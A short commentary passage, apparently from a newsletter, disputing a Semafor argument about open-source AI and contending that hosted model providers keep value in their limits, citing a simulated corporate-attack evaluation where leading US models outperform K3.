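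Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that enforcing a ban would be futile and that people should prepare for powerful models without guardrails. Preparation is sensible whatever governments decide, but it doesn't follow that hosted providers should drop their limits. Mowshowitz mocks that idea as releasing a bigger genie because the first is out of its bottle. The leading US models get an average of 11.5 steps further than K3 on the simulated corporate attack, and their limits still keep that extra ability from people who can't get past them.
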